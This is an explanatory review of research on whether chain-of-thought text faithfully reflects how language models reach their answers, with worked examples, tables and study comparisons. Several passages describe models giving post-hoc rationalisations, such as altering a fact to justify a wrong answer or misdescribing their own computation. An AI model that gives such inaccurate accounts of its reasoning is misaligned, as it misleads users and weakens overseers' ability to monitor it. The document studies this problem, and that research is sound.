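# Early evidence on whether chain-of-thought text reflects the computation behind model answers

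## What would it mean for written reasoning to reflect how a model reached its answer?

A chain of thought is a series of reasoning steps that a language model writes in ordinary language before its final answer. In 2022 researchers found that large models answered many more questions correctly when they wrote such steps first. The steps looked like an explanation, and many people took them as a record of how the model had reached its answer. Other experiments that year gave reasons to doubt this. Some answers did not follow from the text just above them, some right answers came after wrong steps, and some answers seemed not to depend on the text at all. Researchers use the term "faithfulness" for how accurately the reasoning text represents the process that produced the answer.

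Many later papers rely on chain-of-thought text being a true account of the model's computation. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify excerpts from 1,000 papers on chain of thought, dating from April 2024 to June 2025. They estimate that 21.7% of the papers needed this assumption, either for their method or for a safety argument.

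### How a model writes

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To produce an answer, a program picks one token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. Experiments in 2022 commonly used greedy decoding, in which the program always picks the most probable token. Each new token depends on all the text before it, including the question and whatever the model has written since.

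*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) showed that a large enough model can pick up a task from its input alone. The model, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A few-shot prompt puts demonstrations, which are worked examples of the task, before a new case. For translation into French, the demonstrations would be English sentences with their French versions, and the new case would be an English sentence without one. The model continues the pattern without any change to its parameters.

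Few-shot prompting worked poorly for problems with several steps. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) suggested that one reason was the network's fixed number of layers. If the network must answer immediately, it gets the same amount of computation for a hard problem as for an easy one. They therefore had the model write intermediate results in a "scratchpad" before answering. For 29 + 57, it writes that 9 + 7 gives 6 and carries 1, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and then the answer, 86. With four demonstrations in the prompt, the scratchpad raised accuracy on a polynomial evaluation test from 8.8% to 20.1%.

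Nye and colleagues thought the scratchpad helped partly because writing more text gives the model more computation, and partly because the model can look back at intermediate results it has written down. If so, the text is part of the computation. They also read the scratchpads to find where models went wrong, so the practice of using this kind of text to diagnose errors began with scratchpads, the forerunner of chain of thought.

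### Chain-of-thought prompting and its first claims

In January 2022, Wei, Wang and colleagues did something similar in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using ordinary sentences and no extra training. In one of their demonstrations, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. A standard prompt gives the question and the answer, 11. The chain-of-thought prompt adds the steps in between: Roger started with 5 balls, 2 cans of 3 are 6 balls, and 5 + 6 = 11. The model is then given a new question about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more. It answered 27 after the standard prompt, but after the chain-of-thought prompt it wrote out that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

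The best-known result comes from PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, on a set of math word problems called GSM8K. PaLM solved 17.9% of the problems with standard prompts and 56.9% with eight chain-of-thought demonstrations. The previous best was 55%, from a version of GPT-3 trained specifically for the task. Chain-of-thought prompting lowered the score of a smaller PaLM, with 8 billion parameters, from 4.9% to 4.1%. On the easiest problems, which take a single step, the largest PaLM scored 94.1% with or without the reasoning text, so it could evidently get those right without writing anything down first.

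Wei and colleagues described chain-of-thought text as "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model" that suggests how the model might have reached an answer and helps a person find where the reasoning went wrong. In the same sentence, they said that fully characterising the computation behind an answer remained an open question. They also left open whether the network was really "reasoning", and warned that nothing guarantees correct reasoning paths. In an appendix, they wrote that earlier work on natural-language explanations mostly aimed at interpretability, whereas interpretability was "just a side effect" of their own method. They did not claim that the text is the model's reasoning.

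It also goes beyond what the paper measured. Wei and colleagues read a sample of outputs by hand and ran some ablations (experiments that remove or change one ingredient of a method), but their main results all measure final-answer accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. That was normal at the time. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Huang and Chang, 2022), a survey published at the end of that year, found that most studies reported accuracy without examining the steps in detail. Huang and Chang thought models might only be generating a "reasoning-like response". Yet they also listed explainability as a benefit of reasoning, on the grounds that it supplies explicit rationales for a model's predictions.

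A handful of models recur in that year's experiments. Three are from OpenAI: the original GPT-3; text-davinci-001, a successor also trained on instructions and human annotations; and text-davinci-002. Google's are PaLM and the earlier *LaMDA* (2022), which has 137 billion parameters and was trained on dialogue and web pages. The last is Meta AI's *OPT* (2022), which has 175 billion parameters and came out that May.

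"GPT-3" refers to different models in different papers. Wei and colleagues use "GPT-3 175B" to mean text-davinci-002, while Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, use "GPT-3" for the original model. Ye and Durrett found that text-davinci-002 behaved quite differently from the original, and they could find no published account of what OpenAI had changed.

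All of these systems date from 2022 or earlier, and they differ from current ones in training as well as size. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that when a user prompts an ordinary model to think aloud, the text is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as any other output. Developers train today's reasoning models to write long chains of thought and mostly reward the final answer, so the training shapes the text according to how much it contributes to that answer. The rate of unfaithful text in text-davinci-002 is therefore weak evidence about the rate in a current model.

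### Five properties that are easy to confuse

Take an invented question. A bakery packs rolls in bags of 6. It fills 7 bags and has 3 rolls left over. How many rolls did it bake? A model writes that 7 bags of 6 make 42 rolls, that the 3 left over bring the total to 45, and that the answer is 45. Someone who calls this good reasoning could mean several different things:

- The answer is correct. Checking this takes an answer key and nothing else.
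- The steps are valid, so that each one follows from the question and the steps before it. If the text had said that 7 bags of 6 make 40 and that 5 rolls were left over, the total would still be 45, with two mistakes on the way. Ye and Durrett use the word factuality for whether an explanation agrees with the passage or question the model received. The 5 leftover rolls fail that test, since the question says 3.
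- The text and the answer are consistent, meaning that the answer follows from the text as a human reader would judge it. A text that gets to 45 and then announces 48 is inconsistent. A text that starts from 8 bags, gets to 51 and answers 51 is perfectly consistent and wrong.
- The text is plausible: it convinces the person reading it. Ye and Durrett note that their measure of consistency resembles plausibility, because it too relies on how things look to a human.
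- The text is faithful.

A careful reader with the question, the text and the answer can check everything on this list except the last item, faithfulness. Suppose two models write exactly the same sentences about the rolls. The first uses the text, adding 3 to the 42 written there to get 45. The second was trained many times on this puzzle and would output 45 whatever the text said. If an experimenter changes the 42 to 52, the first model answers 55 and the second still answers 45. The original text is correct, valid, consistent and plausible for both models, but it is unfaithful for the second because the multiplication it describes did not affect the answer.

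Written reasoning can also be faithful but wrong. If the first model had written that 7 bags of 6 make 40 and then answered 43, its text would faithfully record a mistaken calculation.

The distinction between plausible and faithful explanations predates chain-of-thought prompting. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew it for explanations of language systems in general in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, after finding that many researchers conflated the two. They argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human ratings of explanations, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's process would already understand the model and not need the explanation. In their view, even a careful rater's judgment measures only plausibility.

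Jacovi and Goldberg are equally wary of treating an explanation's usefulness as evidence that it is faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever a model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, although the highlights reflect nothing about how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual grounds. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be worse than any alternative.

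Their paper also describes systems in which a separate component learns from human-written explanations to produce text about a model's decision. This training encourages text that sounds right but does nothing to make it faithful. The same concern applies fairly directly to chain of thought. Language models learn largely from human writing, and the demonstrations in Wei and colleagues' main prompts were also written by people, so we should expect the output to resemble good human reasoning whether or not the network works that way.

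Jacovi and Goldberg proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may differ between models, tasks and individual inputs. Every explanation loses information by simplifying, so a determined critic will always find some input on which it departs from the model. On this view, a single unfaithful chain of thought is weak evidence about the method as a whole, and it is more useful to measure how often and where unfaithfulness occurs.

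### Through the text or past it

A chain of thought has one advantage over the explanations that Jacovi and Goldberg had in mind, because it comes before the answer and so can at least be a cause of it. Reasons that a model gives after its answer cannot have produced that answer. A post-hoc rationalisation is text written to fit an answer already settled.

But when the network computes the answer, its input still contains the question as well as the reasoning text. The question can affect the answer through the text, by shaping steps that the network then uses, or directly, as with the memorised puzzle. It probably does both in most cases.

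Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, turn this picture into definitions. They write P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer, and ask for three things:

- Sufficiency: H(A | C) is low. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so a person who saw only the text could predict the answer fairly well.
- Completeness: I(P; A | C) is close to zero. I is mutual information, so for a person who has the text, seeing the prompt as well adds almost nothing about the answer.
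- Necessity: the answer depends causally on the text, so that changing the text changes the answer.

The memorised puzzle shows why the third condition, necessity, is needed. Its text is sufficient because it points clearly to 45, and complete because the question adds nothing once a reader has the text. It fails only on necessity, and readers can't detect that from transcripts alone. Someone has to change the text and see whether the answer changes.

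In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether models' answers depend on their written reasoning by changing that reasoning, for example by inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it. The answers depended heavily on the text in some tasks and very little in others.

The design of the networks gives some reason to expect written reasoning to carry part of the computation. Nearly all of these models are transformers, in which information moves upward through the layers while the network computes a token. According to Korbak and colleagues, the only way to bring a result from a late layer back to an early one is to write it down as a token and read it in again. A long enough series of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text. Counting the rolls in seven bags takes far fewer steps, and a large model can probably do that sum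 in its layers. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies that fit this argument, both of which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. However, the argument shows only that a hard problem forces some information into the text. The network may use the words differently from how a reader understands them, and other influences on the answer may not appear in the text.

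Researchers currently disagree about how much a text can leave out and still count as faithful. Barez and colleagues ask that the steps matter to the answer, that the answer depend on them, and that the text disclose every critical cause. They add soundness, meaning correct reasoning, but concede that it is not strictly required, since a model can reason badly and report that reasoning truthfully.

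They illustrate the failure with a right triangle whose legs measure 5 and 12 cm. A model works out the third side, 13, and adds up the perimeter, 30. If someone inserts a false line into the prompt stating that 5 + 12 + 13 = 32, the model may copy 32 into its last step and give it as the answer without mentioning where the number came from. Barez and colleagues would call this text unfaithful. Under a literal reading of Jia and colleagues' formula, it could still count as complete, because the text contains the 32 and the prompt adds no further information about the answer. The two papers use the same word for different requirements. Jia and colleagues require that the answer be recoverable from the text, while Barez and colleagues require that the text disclose where the answer came from.

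Barez and colleagues also cite a real case, in which Lindsey and colleagues traced the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The network combined a rough lookup, something near 36 plus something near 60, with other features that did the addition. When a user asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying the one. This is good evidence that a model's account of its own computation can be wrong, but weaker evidence about chain of thought. The model gave this account after it had answered, so the account could not have helped produce the answer.

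Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the strict standard on omissions. A network performs a huge number of operations simultaneously, so any short text about its computation has to leave most of them out. They think many tests wrongly count this incompleteness as unfaithfulness. They took chains of thought that had failed the usual test, in which a hint in the prompt changes the answer but the text never mentions the hint, and replaced each text with three dots. For one small model and one type of hint, the answer changed in about 60% of cases, so the original texts in those cases had affected the answer. In many other settings the share was much lower, though often above 20%. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that omitting a hint is not enough to prove a chain of thought unfaithful, but they do not claim that all chains of thought are faithful.

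## Did the models' answers follow from the explanations they wrote?

In 2022 Ye and Durrett checked whether the answers of four models (OPT, the original GPT-3, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002) followed from the explanations written with them. They concluded that the explanations were mostly consistent with the answers but often factually wrong. In some settings, though, the explanations often contradicted the answers.

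### The questions and the prompts

Ye and Durrett used 250 test questions from each of three datasets:

- SYNTH is a set of puzzles that they generated from templates. In one passage, Christopher agrees with Kevin, Tiffany agrees with Matthew, Mary hangs out with Danielle, and James hangs out with Thomas. Kevin and Danielle are students, while Matthew and Thomas are plumbers. Who hangs out with a student? The answer is Mary, and finding it takes two sentences from the passage. The two verbs and two professions occur in every combination, so there is no shortcut.
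- ADVHOTPOT has questions that require facts from two paragraphs. Each question comes with those two paragraphs and two decoys with similar wording. Ye and Durrett chose the questions so that GPT-3, prompted without explanations, had got half of them right.
- E-SNLI asks whether one sentence makes another true, false or neither. If a person in black is bowling, is the person a girl? The answer is "neither", because not every person is a girl.

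The prompts contained 16 demonstrations for SYNTH, 6 for ADVHOTPOT and 32 for E-SNLI. In the explain-then-predict format, the model writes its explanation before its answer. In the predict-then-explain format, it answers first, so its own explanation cannot influence the answer, although the explanations in the demonstrations still can.

Explanations raised accuracy less than might be expected from earlier results on math problems. With the explanation before the answer, text-davinci-002 improved on all three datasets, for example from 72.0% to 86.9% on SYNTH. For text-davinci-001, accuracy rose only from 54.8% to 58.5% on SYNTH and from 53.2% to 58.2% on ADVHOTPOT, and it fell from 56.8% to 41.8% on E-SNLI. OPT dropped from 40.5% to 29.6% on SYNTH. Ye and Durrett note that the large gains in earlier work came from program-like tasks such as addition, whereas their tasks depend on reading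 a passage. Results are also mixed for newer models. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) tested four of them on six benchmarks. Explanations in the demonstrations often helped on classification tasks, but their effect on math varied with the model and the source of the explanations.

### How they judged an explanation

A program checked the explanations on SYNTH, which have a fixed form, such as "Danielle is a student and Mary hangs out with Danielle". An explanation is factual if both halves appear word for word in the passage. It is consistent if the same person links the two halves, the answer is the person doing the action, and the verb and profession match the question.

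For ADVHOTPOT, the authors read the explanations from text-davinci-001 themselves. On 100 examples that more than one of them read, their factuality judgments agreed well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement). They report no agreement figure for consistency. On E-SNLI they judged only consistency, because the explanations there often rely on common sense that a passage cannot confirm. They judged only explanations written after the answer, since the model performed much worse on E-SNLI when the explanation came first.

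A failure on ADVHOTPOT shows the difference between consistency and factuality. The question asks how many chapters Yōko Shōji's most famous manga has. The passages identify the manga as *Seito Shokun!* and say its chapters fill 24 volumes, while a decoy paragraph gives 64 for a different title. The model correctly identified *Seito Shokun!*, but wrote that it has 64 chapters and answered 64. The explanation is consistent, since the answer follows from it, but it isn't factual.

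The other question is whether George Atzerodt or Andrew Johnson was older. The model wrote that Atzerodt was born on June 12, 1835 and Johnson on December 29, 1808, which agrees with the passages. It then answered Atzerodt, who was 26 years younger, so the explanation is factual but inconsistent with the answer.

The dates may have played no part in the second answer, or the model may have used them but compared them the wrong way round, taking the later year to mean the greater age. If it did compare them wrongly, the text would accurately record what went into the answer but leave out the faulty step. Ye and Durrett took their consistency results to show that a model's internal "reasoning" does not always align with its explanations. That may well be right, but an inconsistent transcript is not enough on its own to establish it.

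### What they measured

The table gives the percentage of answers that were correct and of explanations that were factual and consistent. Each row is based on a single set of demonstrations, so small differences mean little.

| Model | Dataset | Written first | Correct | Factual | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | SYNTH | Explanation | 30.0 | 77.2 | 47.2 |
| OPT | SYNTH | Answer | 39.6 | 64.0 | 81.2 |
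| GPT-3 | SYNTH | Explanation | 46.8 | 59.2 | 64.8 |
| GPT-3 | SYNTH | Answer | 52.4 | 52.4 | 83.2 |
| text-davinci-001 | SYNTH | Explanation | 58.4 | 72.8 | 64.8 |
| text-davinci-001 | SYNTH | Answer | 54.8 | 51.6 | 95.2 |
| text-davinci-002 | SYNTH | Explanation | 86.0 | 91.6 | 85.2 |
| text-davinci-002 | SYNTH | Answer | 81.6 | 83.2 | 96.4 |
| text-davinci-001 | ADVHOTPOT | Explanation | 62.0 | 79.6 | 91.2 |
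| text-davinci-001 | ADVHOTPOT | Answer | 54.0 | 69.2 | 82.0 |
| text-davinci-001 | E-SNLI | Answer | 62.0 | not judged | 98.8 |

The paper's main finding, that explanations were mostly consistent with the answers but often not factual, fits most of these rows. With the better of the two formats, text-davinci-001's consistency was above 90% on every dataset. The models were frequently inconsistent only on SYNTH with the explanation first, where three of the four were factual more often than consistent.

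Even on SYNTH, "contradicted" is too strong a word for many of the failures. For example, when asked who hangs out with a student, the model might write that Kevin is a student and Christopher agrees with Kevin, then answer "Christopher". Both statements are true and lead to that name. Under the rule, the explanation is still inconsistent because it says "agrees with" instead of "hangs out with".

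We can use the table to put a lower bound on failures of this general kind. If a SYNTH explanation is both factual and consistent, the answer must be right. When OPT wrote the explanation first, its explanations were factual for 77.2% of the questions, but it answered only 30.0% correctly. So for at least 47% of the questions it wrote two true sentences and a wrong answer, and these make up most of the 52.8% that the program marked inconsistent. We can't tell from the figures how many of the true sentences contradicted the answer and how many addressed a different question.

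### Consistent explanations that could not have mattered

On SYNTH, all four models' explanations were most consistent with their answers when they came after the answers, and so could not have caused them. For text-davinci-001, consistency was 64.8% with the explanation first and 95.2% with the answer first. For OPT, the figures were 47.2% and 81.2%.

A high consistency score does not prove that a model's explanations are faithful. In one printed example, the question is who calls a governor. The passage says that Matthew calls Richard, who is a governor, and that Tiffany calls Nicholas, who is a musician. The model answered Tiffany and then wrote, "because Nicholas is a governor and Tiffany calls Nicholas." It had already given the wrong name, and it changed a fact to make the explanation support that name. The explanation is fully consistent with the answer, but it is a post-hoc rationalisation.

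Part of the gap between the formats comes from the wording of the demonstrations. In an appendix, Ye and Durrett tested every model except OPT with the two halves of each explanation swapped, as in "Mary hangs out with Danielle and Danielle is a student". Consistency rose to between 97.6% and 100% in both formats, so the gap nearly disappeared. But when text-davinci-001 gave the explanation first, its factuality fell from 72.8% to 53.6%, and its average accuracy from 58.5% to 50.6%.

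A plausible reason is that the original wording makes the model choose one of the two students before writing anything about who hangs out with whom. If it picks the wrong one, it can stick to the facts but stop addressing the question. In the swapped version, the model starts with someone who hangs out with somebody, and ending the sentence with "is a student" always fits the question, whether or not it is true. Swapping the two clauses made the explanations look far more coherent but less accurate. I think this is better evidence against relying on consistency than the gap between the formats.

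The pattern was reversed on ADVHOTPOT, where text-davinci-001 was consistent 91.2% of the time with the explanation first and 82.0% with the answer first. Ye and Durrett don't explain the reversal, but one of their examples may help to. Asked where Mike DiNunno's basketball team is based, the model answered "Cheshire Phoenix", which is the team's name. It then explained, correctly, that he plays for the Cheshire Phoenix and that the team is based in Ellesmere Port. The explanation therefore contained the right answer and was not changed to fit the wrong one. Whether models rationalise an early answer or drift away from it seems to depend on the task.

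### Using false explanations to catch wrong answers

Whether an explanation was factual helped predict whether the answer was correct. For text-davinci-001 on SYNTH, with the answer first, 89.6% of cases had either a factual explanation and a right answer or a nonfactual explanation and a wrong answer. On ADVHOTPOT, with the explanation first, the figure was 80.0%. Consistency was a poorer guide, matching correctness in only 57.2% and 68.4% of cases, respectively. On SYNTH, nearly every explanation was consistent, including those for wrong answers, so consistency could do little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

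Ye and Durrett used the factuality of explanations to filter the answers of text-davinci-001 on SYNTH. A program went through the model's five most probable answers in order, checked each explanation against the passage, and kept the first answer whose explanation was factual. Accuracy rose from 52.4% to 74.8%.

That is a large gain, but it depends on being able to check facts by exact matching. For the other datasets they used word overlap as a stand-in. Let E be the set of words in an explanation sentence and P the words in a paragraph. The sentence's score is

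V(E) = max over P of |E ∩ P| / |E|,

the largest share of its words found in any one paragraph. On ADVHOTPOT, an explanation receives the score of its worst sentence. A small calibrator, p̂ = softmax(W[p; v] + b), then combines this score v with the model's original probabilities p to give adjusted ones. Its parameters W and b come from a few dozen extra labelled examples.

With 128 labelled examples, the calibrator raised accuracy on E-SNLI from 59.4% to 68.5%. A version without the overlap score reached 65.4%, so most of the improvement came from adjusting the probabilities and about 3 points came from the explanations. On ADVHOTPOT, the calibrator was used to rank answers by how likely they were to be right. Average accuracy, measured as the system moves from answering only its most confident questions to answering them all, rose from 64.4 to 68.8. The authors acknowledge that word overlap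 is a crude measure. A sentence with one wrong number, like the one about the manga, can share nearly all its words with the passage.

None of this requires the explanations to be faithful. The SYNTH filter used text that the model wrote after its answer, so the text helped to spot errors even though it had played no part in producing them. Jacovi and Goldberg had warned against treating usefulness as evidence of faithfulness, and these explanations were useful without being faithful.

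Getting the benefit also takes a program or a careful reader. Ye and Durrett warned that the explanations are grammatical and look very convincing, so they may lead users to believe wrong answers. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), a later user study, supports this. Participants judged answers they could not verify, and reasoning traces and after-the-fact explanations made them more likely to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong. Neither format helped them tell right answers from wrong ones, and only one other format in the study did.

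### Earlier work on explanations and labels

Researchers had studied similar problems in smaller models trained on human-written explanations. In *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) looked for contradictions among the explanations written by a network trained on E-SNLI's explanations. They turned the network's explanations into contradictory statements by removing a "not" or changing the sentence pattern, and trained a second network to work backwards to inputs that might elicit those statements. For a premise about a man snowboarding in midair, the target network wrote that snowboarding is done outside when given one hypothesis, and that it is not when given another.

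Starting from 9,824 test items, the researchers found 540 distinct pairs of contradictory explanations. They read 100 of these pairs and judged 82% of the generated inputs realistic, which suggests about 443 valid pairs. The network they tested used a separate component to choose its label from the explanation alone, and that component was right about 97% of the time. So a model's answers can follow closely from its explanations even when its explanations for different questions contradict each other.

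Camburu and colleagues noted that contradictory explanations are not necessarily unfaithful. Suppose a model looks at the same photo twice, and writes that it contains a dog when asked about animals but that it doesn't when asked about huskies. The model may have detected the dog only the first time, in which case both explanations would be faithful and the error would be in its image recognition. In the Atzerodt answer too, the explanation may be unfaithful, or it may accurately reflect faulty processing.

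Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, looked inside the network for a link between answer and explanation. They trained T5, a model with 220 million parameters, to write a label followed by an explanation, and ran two tests:

- They added random noise to the network's input. If the same process produces the label and the explanation, both should break down at about the same noise level, and they did. Asked what people eating a hamburger with friends are trying to do, the model answered "have fun" with a sensible explanation up to a noise variance of 15. At 20 it produced neither a proper answer nor a proper explanation.
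- They identified the input words that mattered most for the label, hid them, and retrained the model. Its explanations got worse by more than they did when random words were hidden. Hiding the words that mattered most for the explanation likewise hurt the labels.

The models passed both tests, which Wiegreffe and colleagues describe as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. The label and the explanation both depend on the question, so damaging the question could harm both even if the network produced them separately. The models also wrote the explanation after the label, so the explanation cannot have led to the label, even if the two are linked.

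In *FRAME*, Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022) examined automatic scores that measure how much an explanation helps an observer guess the model's label. They argued that the label itself should score highest as an explanation. "The answer is Mary because the answer is Mary" is perfectly consistent with the answer "Mary" but gives no reason for it.

### The same check on newer models

By 2025, large models rarely failed this check on ordinary questions in English. In *Beg to Differ*, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) took about 65,000 chains of thought from six Llama and Qwen models answering multiple-choice questions, mostly on history and politics. They removed the final answer from each text and had another model choose the option that the reasoning supported, or mark the reasoning as inconclusive. The result did not match the original answer in 0.9% to 3.1% of cases in English and 8.5% to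 13.3% in Korean. When the original answer was wrong, the English rate rose to between 3.4% and 12.9%.

Hiding the answer from the judge improves on the 2022 method, since a judge who has seen the answer may read support into the text. However, the judging model agreed with human readers on only 62.5% of a sample of 24, and it read non-English texts in machine translation, so I trust the broad pattern more than the exact rates. The judging model flagged unsupported claims and ambiguous facts more often than illogical leaps, which is similar to Ye and Durrett's finding that factuality was the weaker point.

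Santano (2026), in *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, applied a similar check to transcripts of safety tests and found much more variation, with inconsistency rates from 0% to 26%. On open-ended moral questions, the rate was about 1% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10% for gpt-oss-120b. The highest rate, 26%, was Gemini's on multiple-choice questions about the stages of a model's training.

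That figure may be unreliable. Google's interface supplies only a summary of Gemini's reasoning, and a short summary could easily fall into one of Santano's categories of inconsistency, reasoning too thin to have produced the answer. The judging model, Claude Opus 4.6, also missed all five examples of self-contradictory reasoning in a set of 60 transcripts that Santano had labelled to test it.

### Training models to match their explanations

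Because a single transcript cannot establish faithfulness, some tests change the question or the reasoning and check whether the model's outputs still fit together. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue that these tests measure self-consistency, a weaker property than faithfulness. Self-consistency is broader than the consistency that Ye and Durrett measured within one output. A model could pass such tests even if one internal process produced its answers and another produced its explanations.

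Parcalabescu and Frank ran the existing tests on the same 11 models and five tasks and got different results from different tests. In 2026, Dhaini and colleagues similarly found that two newer measures differed substantially in which explanations they rated as faithful. At least some of these tests must therefore be measuring something other than faithfulness.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose to make self-consistency a goal of training. Ordinary training scores each output separately. They would add a function φ that looks at several inputs and outputs together, giving 0 if they fit and −1 if they don't. Training would then maximise

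L(θ) + λ E[φ],

where θ stands for the model's parameters, L is the usual objective, E[φ] is the average consistency score, and λ sets how much consistency counts.

For chain of thought, the developer takes a factor that the reasoning text presents as decisive, changes it in the question, and runs the model again. Suppose a model answers that Johnson was older than Atzerodt and gives their birth dates as its reason. The developer changes Johnson's birth year in the passage from 1808 to 1848. If the answer depends on the dates, the model should now name Atzerodt. If it still names Johnson, the pair scores −1. This test is stricter than Ye and Durrett's because the explanation has to predict the model's answer to a question the model hasn't yet seen.

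Pres and colleagues raise several objections to their own proposal. A model might satisfy φ by becoming so cautious that it never says anything it could contradict, so they keep the ordinary objective alongside it. Consistency might also reduce accuracy on tasks that need flexibility. They accept that consistent behaviour and explanations do not guarantee honesty, since a model could consistently pursue a bad policy, and plausible reasons easily sway human judges. They still expect consistent models to be easier to oversee, because a deceptive strategy would be harder to keep up across many related inputs. That seems reasonable to me if the inputs are varied enough, but they argue for it without demonstrating it experimentally.

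Some experimental evidence suggests that training of this kind can work. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained gpt-oss-120b and several Qwen3 models, rewarding reasoning text that let a second model predict the trained model's answer to a changed question. When the text misled the second model, the trained model rewrote it, and training favoured the rewrite over the original.

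The results depended heavily on the kind of change made to the prompt. The score for detecting a planted hint's influence rose by 35 points when the change was adding or removing the hint. Prediction accuracy rose by only 2 points on more general changes, such as asking for the least of something instead of the most. The improvement also did not carry over to hints that argued against an option instead of for it, so the models may have learned to report one kind of influence without becoming more faithful in general.

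## How often did a right answer come with wrong reasoning, or a wrong answer with sound reasoning?

Wei and colleagues found flawed reasoning behind only one or two of 50 right answers to school math problems. Later counts range from about 1% to half of right answers. The models and problems differed, but much of the spread probably comes from differences in what readers counted as a mistake.

### A hundred of LaMDA's answers

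Wei and colleagues randomly sampled 50 right and 50 wrong LaMDA answers on GSM8K and read the reasoning text for each. They report two right answers reached by coincidence in the main text, but one in an appendix. In the appendix's example, 36 penguins are sunbathing, one-third go for a swim, another third go into a cave to eat, and the problem is to find how many are still sunbathing. LaMDA's reasoning text gave each of those thirds as 12 penguins, then gave 12 as the answer without working out how many remained. The answer is right only because the penguins split into three equal groups.

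The second coincidence is probably a problem about apple pies. Grandma Jones cuts 5 pies into 8 pieces each, 14 pieces remain, and the question is how many the guests took. LaMDA wrote that the guests ate 14 pieces and 26 were left, then answered 26. The answer is right, but the text swaps the eaten and uneaten pieces. An early version of the paper printed this text as an example of correct reasoning. The final version thanks a reader for pointing out a mistake in the manual analysis, so the authors may have corrected the count in one place and not the other.

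Three more texts with right answers contain false statements, which Wei and colleagues treated as minor imperfections. In one, each of two houses has 8 extra windows, when the correct number is 4 each, or 8 in total. Another contains the equation 60 − 1/3 = 40, and a third uses 20 × 10 = 2 to calculate a discount of 20 cents on each of 10 gallons. With the penguin and pie examples, five of the 50 texts are flawed, or 10%. An appendix caption gives the number of imperfect texts as seven, but the appendix shows only six.

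Whichever count is right, the sample is small. Two cases in 50 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly 1% to 13%. LaMDA also solved only 14.3% of the benchmark, about 190 of 1,319 problems, and these were presumably the easiest for it. The count is therefore weak evidence about reasoning on harder problems.

Wei and colleagues sorted the 50 wrong answers by what it would take to repair the reasoning:

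- Correct the arithmetic (8%). Dan has 3 rose bushes with 25 roses each and 8 thorns on each rose. LaMDA wrote 3 × 25 × 8 = 300, when the product is 600.
- Replace a number (16%). Jill coaches for 15 hours a week, 50 weeks a year. To find her yearly hours, LaMDA multiplied 15 by 30, which is her hourly pay.
- Add one missing step (22%). One recipe has 20 instructions and another has twice as many. LaMDA worked out that the second has 40, and gave 40 as the total for both.
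- Rewrite much of the text (54%). Gretchen has 110 coins, with 30 more gold coins than silver. LaMDA subtracted 30 from 110, called the remaining 80 coins silver, and answered that 30 were gold. She has 70 gold coins.

The paper describes the first 46% as almost correct. That is fair as a guide to improving the model, but reasoning that leaves out a necessary step isn't sound. Only the 8% whose only error was arithmetic come close to sound reasoning with a wrong answer.

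Even the 8% may be too high. Wei and colleagues also had a Python program do LaMDA's arithmetic, which raised its score from 14.3% to between 17% and 18%. If correct arithmetic alone would have fixed 8% of the wrong answers, the score should have risen by about 7 points. The 8% comes from only four cases in 50, so a true rate of around 4% would fit both results.

In the thorn, recipe and coin examples, LaMDA's answers are wrong but consistent with its written reasoning, because each is the last number it worked out in the text. We would expect this if the model took its answers from its own text, but it does not prove that the model did.

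### How often a guess comes out right

Wei and colleagues warned that they probably found few right answers with wrong reasoning partly because the questions called for a number, and a model is unlikely to guess the right one when any number is possible. They thought that models were much more likely to reach a right answer through wrong reasoning on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, which include all the commonsense tests in their paper.

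Simple arithmetic shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model reasons soundly, and answers correctly, on a share s of the questions, and picks at random among k options on the rest. The share of its right answers with no sound reasoning behind them is

((1 − s)/k) / (s + (1 − s)/k).

If a model reasons soundly on 60 of 100 two-option questions and gets half of the other 40 right by luck, 20 of its 80 right answers, or 25%, have flawed reasoning. With five options, it gets 8 of the 40 right by luck, which is about 12% of its 68 right answers. With a hundred options, the share is under 1%.

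Luck accounts for a larger share of right answers in weaker models. If a model reasons soundly on only 20 of 100 questions and guesses at random on the rest, luck accounts for 67% of its right answers when each question has two options, 44% with five and 4% with a hundred.

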